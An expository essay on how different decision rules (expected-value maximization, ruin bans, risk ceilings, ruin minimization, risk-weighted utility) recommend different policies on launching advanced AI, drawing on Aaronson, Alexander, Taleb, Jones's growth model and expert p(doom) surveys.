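# When avoiding ruin and maximizing expected value recommend different AI policies

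## Two rules for judging a gamble that could end everything

Advanced AI could bring cures, discoveries and great wealth, but some of its developers think it could also lead to human extinction. Governments and companies can launch such systems, delay them, restrict them or not build them at all. Each choice resembles a bet with some chance of a large gain and some chance of ruin, a loss after which nobody can act or recover.

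People often disagree about AI policy because they disagree about facts, especially how likely ruin is. They can also disagree when they accept all the same probabilities, because they judge gambles by different rules. One rule is to maximize expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh a chance of ruin. The other rule is to avoid ruin by never accepting more than a very small chance of it, whatever the benefits.

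### The exchange between Aaronson and Alexander

In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. He also recalled the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s, who felt certain they were saving the world but drove up the cost of nuclear energy, which pushed the world towards fossil fuels and climate change.

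The 0.02 was the risk Aaronson would accept in exchange for a guaranteed good, one narrower than everything AI might bring, though some readers took it for a forecast. It is a rough, personal version of the break-even risk, the catastrophe probability at which launching and not launching have equal expected value. He gave his forecast in March, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* There he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2 percent. He gave a similar chance, perhaps a higher one, to the race playing a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured going on with the research "with extreme caution".

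The two numbers coincide by accident, and the forecast should not be relied on heavily. In December, Aaronson explained with some irony in *On being wrong about AI* how he had reached it. He took the geometric mean of what his friends in the rationalist community, who worry a great deal about AI, might consider sane (about 50 percent) and what all his other friends might consider sane (about 0.1 percent). His view had also shifted by 2025, when he read a draft of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his preliminary thoughts on the draft, he was still much less confident of doom than they were, but he now held that governments need to take a more cautious approach and that citizens should press them to.

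In 2023, the essayist Scott Alexander accepted the nuclear example and added those of ethics boards that delay life-saving medical research and planning rules that make housing scarce. But he argued that AI differs from these cases in how much is at stake, and he used the Kelly rule from gambling to explain why that matters.

Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet any sum once a day, double or nothing, on a coin flip that she guesses correctly 75 percent of the time. Every dollar she stakes returns $1.50 on average, so she maximizes her expected winnings by staking everything each day. After five days her average fortune is about $7,600, but there is a 76 percent chance that she has nothing. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule chooses the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. *Growth Versus Security in Dynamic Investment Analysis* notes that this also maximizes the long-run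 growth rate of her fortune. In this game, she stakes half her money each day. She never stakes everything if there is any chance of losing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Alexander took only the general lesson from this, that you should not stake everything at once, even on an excellent bet. A world that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well or badly, probably ends up rich, with a handful of people dead in accidents. If it tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that everyone dies.

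Someone who maximizes expected value would take those ten bets if the prize were large enough. If each success triples the value of the world, the ten bets multiply its expected value by almost 58, all of which comes from the one outcome where every bet succeeds and the world becomes 59,049 times as good as today. The maximizer would therefore accept, and anyone who wants to avoid ruin would refuse. But Alexander's example depends heavily on its even odds. At Aaronson's 2 percent risk of ruin per bet, humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving ten bets, and ruin becomes more likely than survival only at the thirty-fifth. Alexander also did not think civilization must always refuse bets of this kind. He observed that the first vaccination carried some absurdly small chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he agreed that a world that never tries to build AI and is eventually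 destroyed by something else is a depressing prospect.

### Why ruin differs from a large loss

In probability theory ruin is an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but never leave. A gambler who has lost half her money can win it back; a gambler who has lost all of it has left the table. This gives repeated risks an arithmetic of their own. If a single exposure brings ruin with probability p, the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of ruin somewhere along the way is

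1 − (1 − p)^n.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues give one in ten thousand as an example of an individually small risk. A thousand exposures at that rate bring the chance of ruin to 9.5 percent, ten thousand to 63 percent, and fifty thousand to more than 99 percent. They argue that a policy of accepting such risks ends in ruin with near certainty, even though each exposure looks reasonable as a one-off, because the reasoning that makes one acceptable also makes the next acceptable. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

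The formula supports so strong a conclusion only if the exposures continue without end and p does not shrink too quickly. If the first exposure carries a risk of 1 percent and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never reaches 2 percent, however many exposures follow. Whether the conclusion applies to AI is therefore largely a question of fact. Launching one system that then makes the world safer is a single exposure, while a stream of ever more capable models from several competing companies, each model with its own chance of disaster, is closer to what Taleb and his co-authors had in mind.

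### Three rules that share a name

"Avoid ruin" can mean at least three things, and people who use the phrase seldom specify which.

The stricter rule is a ruin ban, which forbids any action that adds a non-negligible probability of ruin, whatever its benefits. The best-known version is the precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues, which applies to fewer cases than its reputation suggests. The action must carry a suspected risk of severe harm to the public domain, such as general health or the global environment. The harm must be systemic, meaning that it can spread, and it must be capable of ending in total, irreversible ruin. Science must also fall short of near-certainty that the action is safe. When all these conditions hold, those who propose the action must prove it safe before going ahead. In all other cases, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They apply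 it to nuclear energy in small quantities, because the harm from an accident stays local and engineers have studied it at length. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed beyond recall. Many biologists would dispute the verdict on crops, but the principle does not depend on it. Aaronson's nuclear example does not refute the ban, because its defenders can agree with him about modest nuclear programmes and still oppose a technology that might kill everyone.

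Taleb and colleagues argue for ignoring benefits by measuring harm as the level of destruction added up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying that harm by any non-zero probability still gives infinity, while the possible gains are finite. Taken literally, the argument also makes doing nothing infinitely bad, because doing nothing leaves some chance of extinction. They partly answer this objection by pointing out that life on earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so we may treat some natural risks as practically zero. This does not apply to nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which have no such record.

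A less absolute rule is a risk ceiling, a fixed maximum probability of ruin, written τ, that applies per decision or per period regardless of the benefits. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, offered one in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He argued, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI says when it*, that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like, and that humanity would accept something close to 1 in 100 million per year. At exactly that rate, the cumulative risk would take about two million years to reach Aaronson's 2 percent.

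For a ceiling on the risk of ruin, the period it covers matters as much as the percentage. Even with a ceiling of 1 percent per decision, fifty decisions that each just meet it add up to an almost 40 percent chance of ruin. Some proposals for AI companies therefore set the ceiling per month.

Someone who follows ruin minimization picks the option with the lowest total probability of ruin from all causes over a stated period. They therefore have to count the background risk, which is the chance of ruin that remains if nobody launches advanced AI. Even before AI, Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2 percent, with nuclear war, runaway climate change and ecological collapse among the causes. If AI adds two percentage points of risk and removes five, a person who cares only about survival should launch it.

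An invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose a government has four options for the coming century, ruin has a value of 0, and survival without AI has a value of 1. The world can end only once, so the probabilities of ruin from the two sources add up.

| Option | Ruin caused by AI | Ruin from other causes | Total ruin | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
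| Never launch | 0% | 6% | 6% | 1 | 0.94 |
| Launch a narrow system | 0.5% | 6% | 6.5% | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| Launch a general system after long testing | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2 | 1.94 |
| Launch a general system at once | 10% | 1% | 11% | 4 | 3.56 |

The four rules recommend four different policies based on the same facts. Under a ruin ban, the government never launches, assuming that half a percent counts as a non-negligible risk. If it can add at most 1 percent to the risk through its own decision, it can choose either of the top two rows, and it chooses the narrow system because that is worth more. If it minimizes the risk of ruin, it tests the general system at length before launching it, because the system's protection against other dangers outweighs the risk it adds. If it maximizes expected value, it launches at once.

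Investors have long distinguished two of these rules. Under Roy's safety-first criterion, an investor minimizes the probability that the return falls below some disastrous level, while under Telser's, she maximizes expected return among portfolios that keep this probability below a cap. People debating AI have been less careful to distinguish the rules. This matters because "we must not gamble with extinction" supports the first row of the table on one reading and the third row on another.

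The differences can also disappear when the facts change. If the tested system gave no protection against other dangers, its total risk would be 8 percent, and someone minimizing ruin would choose never to launch, as the defenders of the ban do.

### What the value column leaves open

The example took the value of survival as given, but much of the dispute over AI is about that value. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. An impersonal view also counts possible future people, including those who will exist only if humanity survives, so ruin would mean losing the whole future as well as the lives of everyone now alive. Pure time discounting gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, so it reduces the weight an impersonal view gives to the distant future, sometimes to almost nothing.

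Bounded utility is a measure of value with a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. Suppose the ceiling is 2, twice the value of surviving without AI. The prize for launching at once then falls from 4 to 2, and its expected value falls from 3.56 to 1.78. Launching after long testing is still worth 1.94, so the government that maximizes expected value now waits for the tests, as does the government that minimizes ruin.

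## The break-even risk, and where the two rules part

Putting a ceiling on value was enough to make the government in the last example wait, even though the probabilities stayed the same. The effect of such a change is easier to see with only two options, launching advanced AI and not launching it. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the two are equally good.

Give ruin a value of 0. Call the value of not launching V₀ and the value of a successful launch V₁. A launch succeeds with probability 1 − δ, so its expected value is (1 − δ)V₁. This is higher than V₀ whenever δ is below

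δ* = 1 − V₀/V₁.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) derived the same formula for a planner deciding whether to adopt an AI technology that kills everyone at once with probability δ. Only the ratio of V₀ to V₁ matters, so the unit of value makes no difference. If a successful launch is worth 25 percent more than not launching, the break-even risk is 20 percent. If it is worth twice as much, the break-even risk is 50 percent. If it is worth less than not launching, δ* is negative and no launch is worthwhile, however safe.

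V₀ should be the value of the best alternative, which need not be a world without AI. In the earlier example, launching the general system at once had an expected value of 3.56 and a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause ruin, so V₁ is about 3.96. The break-even risk is 76 percent compared with never launching, which is worth 0.94, and 51 percent compared with launching after long testing, which is worth 1.94. With the ceiling on value, V₁ drops to 1.98 and the break-even risk compared with the tested launch drops to about 2 percent, far below the 10 percent risk of launching at once.

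### The zone of disagreement

Someone who follows a risk ceiling compares δ with τ, and someone who maximizes expected value compares it with δ*. They each accept the launch if δ is below both thresholds and reject it if δ is above both, so they disagree only when δ lies between τ and δ*.

Suppose the ceiling is 1 percent and the break-even risk is 10 percent. At a 5 percent chance of ruin, the maximizer launches but the ceiling forbids it. Both rules accept the launch at 0.5 percent and reject it at 20 percent, so in those cases the decision doesn't depend on which rule is correct.

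The disagreement can also run the other way. Suppose the future is free of other dangers and worth F with or without AI, and a successful launch adds a benefit b. Then V₀ = F and V₁ = F + b, which gives

δ* = b/(F + b).

For b = 10, the break-even risk is 10 percent if F is 90, but only 0.1 percent if F is 9,990. With the larger future and a 0.5 percent chance of ruin, the launch stays under the 1 percent ceiling, but it risks 10,000 units of value to gain 10. The average loss from ruin is 50 units, which exceeds the gain, so the maximizer refuses. Expected value is the more permissive rule only when the benefits of AI are large compared with what ruin would destroy.

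However, a ceiling only determines which launches are allowed. Someone who, like Telser's investor, chooses the most valuable option among those that pass would also refuse to launch in this zone. The maximizer instead disagrees with someone who treats passing the test as reason enough to launch, as a regulator might when licensing any product that meets the standard.

### Background risk and large futures

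The world without AI has its own dangers. Suppose that it carries a background risk β, and that a successful launch removes this risk entirely. Then V₀ = (1 − β)F, and the break-even risk becomes

δ* = 1 − (1 − β)F/(F + b) = β + (1 − β) × b/(F + b).

The first term, β, is the risk worth taking for protection alone. The second is the further risk worth taking for AI's other benefits, and it shrinks as F grows while b stays the same. The break-even risk therefore approaches β, as these figures for b = 10 show:

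| Value of the future (F) | δ* with no background risk | δ* with a background risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 9,990 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 999,990 | 0.001% | 5.001% |

Someone who minimizes the risk of ruin faces a total risk of δ if they launch and β if they don't, so they launch whenever δ is below β. If the future is large enough, an expected-value maximizer uses nearly the same threshold. The two thresholds also converge if AI removes only part of the background risk. If a successful launch cuts that risk from 6 percent to 1 percent, both thresholds are about 5 percent.

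This convergence needs more than a large future. Let F₀ be the value of the future if humanity survives without AI, and F₁ its value if humanity survives with AI. Then

δ* = 1 − (1 − β)F₀/F₁,

which approaches β only if F₀/F₁ approaches 1. In other words, the future must be about equally valuable on both branches. That happened in the table because b stayed at 10 while F grew. If AI instead doubled the value of the future, then with a background risk of 5 percent the break-even risk would be 52.5 percent at every size. Jones gives an example of this kind, in which the same number of people are born each year, all live equally long and the planner does not discount the future. If AI doubles their lifespans, the planner accepts up to a 50 percent chance of extinction, however many people there are. In another of his cases longer lives make the future with AI worth about eleven times as much,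 and the break-even risk exceeds 90 percent.

"About equally valuable" is also a stricter condition than it sounds. When the background risk is 5 percent, the break-even risk rises to 7.8 percent if AI makes the future 3 percent better and falls to 2.1 percent if AI makes it 3 percent worse. Anyone who relies on the convergence therefore has to argue that AI would barely change the average quality of the whole long-run future, which is a bold claim about a technology that might shape everything after it.

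Estimates of β are rough. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites two forecasts that separate AI from other causes. In March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was about one in six, with AI contributing about 10 points. Other causes therefore account for roughly 2 points in the first forecast and 7 in the second. These remainders only approximate β, because neither forecast is conditional on the world deciding against AI.

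Background risk also accumulates over time. If the danger would persist without AI, comparing the one-time risk of a launch with a single century of background risk leaves out much of the protection AI might give.

A ruin ban can forbid the launch even when expected value and ruin minimization both favor it. Someone minimizing ruin would accept a 2 percent launch risk to remove a 5 percent background risk, but a defender of the ban looks only at the 2 percent that the launch adds. A 1 percent ceiling on the risk added by each decision would also forbid the launch.

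One reason to side with the ban is that the added risk comes with the launch, while the protection depends on AI later preventing wars and pandemics. In this example, launching lowers the total risk only if a successful system has at least a 39 percent chance of providing that protection. Below that, someone who minimizes ruin would also refuse to launch, so the dispute is about facts. The remaining argument for the ban is the moral claim that imposing a danger on everyone is worse than leaving an equal danger in place. People who minimize ruin reject that claim, and this disagreement cannot be settled by estimating probabilities.

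### What a value of zero for ruin assumes

Extinction may not be the worst thing that could happen, which makes zero look like a strange value to give it. Jones calls setting death at zero "a free normalization", and as arithmetic he is right. If ruin has some other value R, the break-even risk is

δ* = (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − R),

and adding the same number to all three values leaves it unchanged. V₀ and V₁ simply have to measure how much better each outcome is than ruin.

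The key assumption is that every failed launch is equally bad. An AI system could keep people, or huge numbers of other minds, alive in permanent suffering, which many people would consider worse than extinction. If V₀ = 90, V₁ = 100 and every failure leads to extinction, valued at 0, the break-even risk is 10 percent. If one failure in ten instead leads to an outcome worth −1,000 and the rest lead to extinction, the average failure is worth −100 and the break-even risk falls to 5 percent. But outcomes below zero can also occur without AI, for example under a permanent and brutal world government. Including them lowers V₀ and makes launching more attractive.

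Failures can also be better than extinction. If humans permanently lost control to AI systems but still lived fairly good lives, worth 40 on the same scale, the break-even risk for that kind of failure would be about 17 percent. The break-even risk would likewise be higher for a catastrophe from which survivors partly recovered than for extinction.

Rules against ruin handle these cases badly because they treat extinction and permanent suffering alike, since both end all later chances to act or recover. Suppose a safety measure replaces a 2 percent chance of extinction with a 1 percent chance of permanent suffering. Someone who minimizes the probability of ruin would adopt the measure because it halves that probability, but with the values above, it raises the expected loss from 2 units to 11. Anyone who takes such outcomes seriously needs either a separate, lower limit on their probability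 or some way of weighing how bad each kind of ruin is.

### How far estimates of δ differ

Two people who share a rule and all their values can still disagree about a launch, because estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from near 0 to near 1. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. At these extremes the choice of rule hardly matters. LeCun's figure would fall below almost any ceiling on risk, and a maximizer who accepted Yampolskiy's would launch only if success were worth more than a hundred times the alternative.

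Most researchers fall in between. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Researchers answered its latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 round. Only about 10 percent of those invited to the latest round replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

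Suppose these answers are estimates of δ. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. If a change in values alone raised the break-even risk from 10 to 25 percent, about a quarter of the researchers' estimates would go from at or above the threshold to below it. The verdict would stay the same for the rest.

The choice between the median and the mean also matters. Someone who weights every respondent's estimate equally should use the mean, because the expected value of a launch falls linearly as δ rises. If the break-even risk is 15 percent, launching has the higher expected value at the median estimate of 10 percent, but not at the mean of 18.3 percent.

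But the survey answers are not quite estimates of δ. They combine extinction with disempowerment, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for either one, or for existential catastrophe in general. The question also does not assume that anyone launches. A respondent who answers 10 percent, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI is ever built, must believe that building it carries a 20 percent risk.

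Forecasts also cover different periods and events. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, but the article gives no deadline. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an expert panel surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance of a broader event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if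 AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Most of humanity could survive such an event, so these figures are not estimates of ruin.

Agreement between forecasts is weak evidence if they share a source. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts.

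Human estimates vary partly because people picture the technology differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one camp of experts who see AI as a controllable tool and give low estimates, and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. Evidence about how AI systems behave could narrow that gap, but it could not establish how much future people count or how quickly extra wealth loses its value, the judgements that determine V₀ and V₁.

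### The conditions that move the threshold

Each condition that can bring the rules together or drive them apart changes a particular term of the formula.

| Condition | Term it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly additional benefits lose value | V₁, through b | The faster they lose value, the closer V₁ comes to V₀ and the lower δ* is |
| Whether only existing people count | F and b | Future generations drop out, so δ* depends on what AI does for people alive today |
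| How heavily people discount later benefits and harms | F and b, according to when they arrive | δ* rises if AI's benefits come early compared with the rest of the future, and falls if they come late |
| How large and how good the future would be | F₀/F₁ | δ* approaches β if the ratio approaches 1 |
| How dangerous the world is without AI | β | δ* rises with any background risk that AI would remove |
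| Whether the catastrophe is final | R, the value of a failed launch | δ* rises if survivors can recover |
| How likely a launch is to end in ruin | δ | δ* stays the same, but δ may cross it or cross τ |

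## How quickly additional benefits lose value

The break-even risk rises with the ratio of V₁ to V₀, so it depends on how much better a richer, healthier or more populous world would be than the world without AI. Under the simplest assumption, additional benefits never lose value, and a world with twice as much of everything good is twice as good.

Suppose a bet has a 51 percent chance of doubling the value of the world and otherwise destroys it. The break-even risk for a doubling is 50 percent and the risk of losing is 49 percent, so an expected-value maximizer accepts. The same calculation applies after a win, so they accept again. After ten rounds, expected value is up 22 percent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.12 percent.

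The economist Tyler Cowen offered such a bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in a January 2022 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen proposed a 51 percent chance of a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried never plainly said yes, but he accepted "with one caveat": the two Earths had to be in universes that don't interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence." That is possible after any fixed number of rounds, but ruin would be certain if he never stopped.

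### Jones's model of growth and extinction

A player who values each doubling less than the last might stop playing or never start. Economists usually assume that additional consumption also becomes less valuable, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to someone who is already rich. Jones applied this assumption to AI in a 2023 working paper, later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

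In his first model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g. The AI also carries a risk of extinction δ, which in this model is a yearly rate. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and each survivor then consumes c = c₀e^(gT) every year, where c₀ is today's consumption. A year at that level gives a person a utility of

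u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or ū + log c if γ = 1. The risk-aversion coefficient γ determines how fast extra consumption loses value. The constant ū makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility never exceeds ū.

To choose ū, Jones uses the value Americans place on their lives, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. This is about six times yearly consumption, which is around $40,000 per person. The model expresses the same ratio as

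v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c),

where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life today has a utility of 6 whatever γ is, and the ceiling ū is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in every future year by a share g. It also brings a chance δ of losing all those years, each worth v(c) times its consumption. The planner therefore continues while δv(c) is less than g, and stops at the level of consumption c* where

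v(c*) = g/δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten times consumption instead of six:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
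| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so all three planners refuse to start. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", and with log utility the result is very sensitive to them. At 1.5 percent, the log planner would run the AI for under seven years and accept a total risk of 9.5 percent. At 0.5 percent, they would run it for 140 years and accept 50 percent, so making the AI safer would lead them to accept a higher total risk. A planner with γ = 2 never accepts a total risk above about 5.4 percent in this model, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk.

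The planner with log utility accepts more risk than a gambler who follows the Kelly rule, because Jones gives death a utility of zero instead of minus infinity. On his log scale, extinction is only as bad as everyone living on about $100 a year, a four-hundredth of what the average American consumes today.

Jones also notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. At γ = 2, a year of life for people who consume half as much as the average American is worth only 2.5 times their annual consumption. They would want to start the AI even at a 2 percent yearly risk, but a launch would expose richer people to the same danger. However, the utility curve is unreliable far below the American average. At γ = 3, it implies that life on less than about $11,000 a year is worse than death, which is absurd given that billions of people live on less than that.

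### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and δ is again a one-time chance of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate. Jones finds these break-even risks:

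| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With log utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. But putting a ceiling on utility is not enough to prevent such gambles. At γ = 1.01, the ceiling is 106 and today's utility is 6, so the planner still has a great deal to gain.

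At γ = 2, the ceiling is 7. Raising everyone from 6 to 7 would justify a one-time risk of 1 in 7, or about 14 percent, if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. The table's figure is half that because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway.

Longer lives change the answer because medical gains and extinction losses are both measured in years of life, so the value of a year appears on both sides of the comparison. After allowing for births, Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and a 1 percent annual death rate brings the total to 2 percent. A constant benefit of 1 per year is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50, in total. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. That gain alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 25 percent, and no value of γ brings the break-even risk below this level. Less discounting would raise this minimum.

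Under this reasoning, the certain death of 10 percent of people is equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence, and someone who wants to avoid ruin does reject it. The result also depends on AI causing the longer lives. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate just as soon, the planner would have no reason to accept the extra risk.

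### A ceiling for each person or for the whole world

Jones caps the utility one person can get from a year of life but not the total value of the world, which is a sum over all people and years. Winning Cowen's bet would add a second Earth full of people, so even a planner with γ = 3 would see winning as doubling the world's value and would accept the bet.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) also tests what happens when each additional person adds less value. In these examples, AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The planner accepts a 52 percent risk if value is proportional to population, 36 percent if it follows the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if it follows a more sharply curved function. The 36 percent figure is unreliable because harsimony sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the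 model gives today's population no more value than an empty world. Even so, limiting the value of extra people requires a separate assumption.

Suppose the total value of the world has a ceiling of 100, which it approaches as the number of future lives grows. A future with 100 billion lives is worth 50, one with 10 trillion is worth 99, and one with 10 quadrillion is worth 99.999. If AI would turn the second future into the third, it would multiply the number of lives by a thousand, yet the break-even risk would be only 1 percent. If value were proportional to the number of lives, the break-even risk would be 99.9 percent.

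The same ceiling also reduces the loss from extinction. Losing the largest of these futures is only twice as bad as losing the smallest, although it contains 100,000 times as many lives. Suppose a safety measure sacrifices one unit of value to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. Under the ceiling, it saves at most 0.0001 expected units, so someone maximizing expected value would reject it. If each 100 billion lives added another 50 units, the largest future would be worth 5 million units, and the measure would save 5 expected units, more than the one it sacrifices. Adopting the ceiling therefore weakens the argument for caution based on the number of future lives at stake.

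A ceiling on total value also makes the value of saving humanity depend on who exists elsewhere. If quadrillions of happy beings already lived in a distant galaxy, saving everyone on Earth would add almost nothing to the total.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Someone can also refuse large gambles without believing that benefits lose value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but it seems quite rational for her to choose the first.

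Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows this. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p^1.5, an even chance counts as 0.35, so the gamble is worth only about 35 birds to Sheila. A commenter on *longtermism risk and extinction*, an online version of Pettigrew's argument, pointed out that her choice has other explanations. For example, if a day without birds would disappoint her, its value is below zero and the gamble is worse than it looks.

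With this r, the break-even risk for doubling the value of the world falls from 50 to 37 percent, so Sheila would refuse Cowen's bet. But even a more cautious person would accept a high risk of extinction for a large enough prize. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports Buchak's view that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. A power function with that weighting, roughly p^2.6, still allows a 93 percent risk of extinction if success makes the world a thousand times as good.

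Extra weight on bad outcomes can even count in favor of extinction, if some possible futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew considers a long happy future with a value of 10¹⁹ and a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a long miserable one with a value of −10¹⁹ and a probability of 1 in 10 million. The other possibilities are extinction within a century, with a value close to zero on this scale, and a far more likely middling future. Expected value favors preventing extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

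With r(p) = p^1.5, the weight of the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million and that of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one, enough to outweigh the middling future too. The rule therefore ranks a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity first, doing nothing second, and a charity that prevents extinction third. Pettigrew remains agnostic about whether to accept this conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

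The ranking stays the same under large changes in the probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to how good the best future is. If art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, preventing extinction ranks higher again. A slightly more cautious person, with r(p) = p^1.6, would still favor extinction if the happy future were eight times as good.

Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines eight climbers on one rope. Their leader can't consult them but knows that five would continue up a dangerous slope and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious people a decision affects.

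Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a different explanation of the climbers case, which is that the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation fits a ruin ban better than risk weighting because it concerns who imposes the danger. They also point out that today's choices affect which people will exist and how those people feel about risk. Suppose a couple can have a cautious child now, whose life will be either very happy or very unhappy, or a bold child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. Whichever child they have would have preferred the option the couple rejected, because the cautious child prefers safety and the bold child prefers the gamble.

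Mogensen objects that the principle of respecting people's attitudes to risk gives no guidance about whether future generations should exist, even though it works for eight climbers. Applying the principle means assessing each person's prospects by their own attitude to risk and then adding up the results, but someone who exists in only some of the possible futures has no overall prospect to assess.

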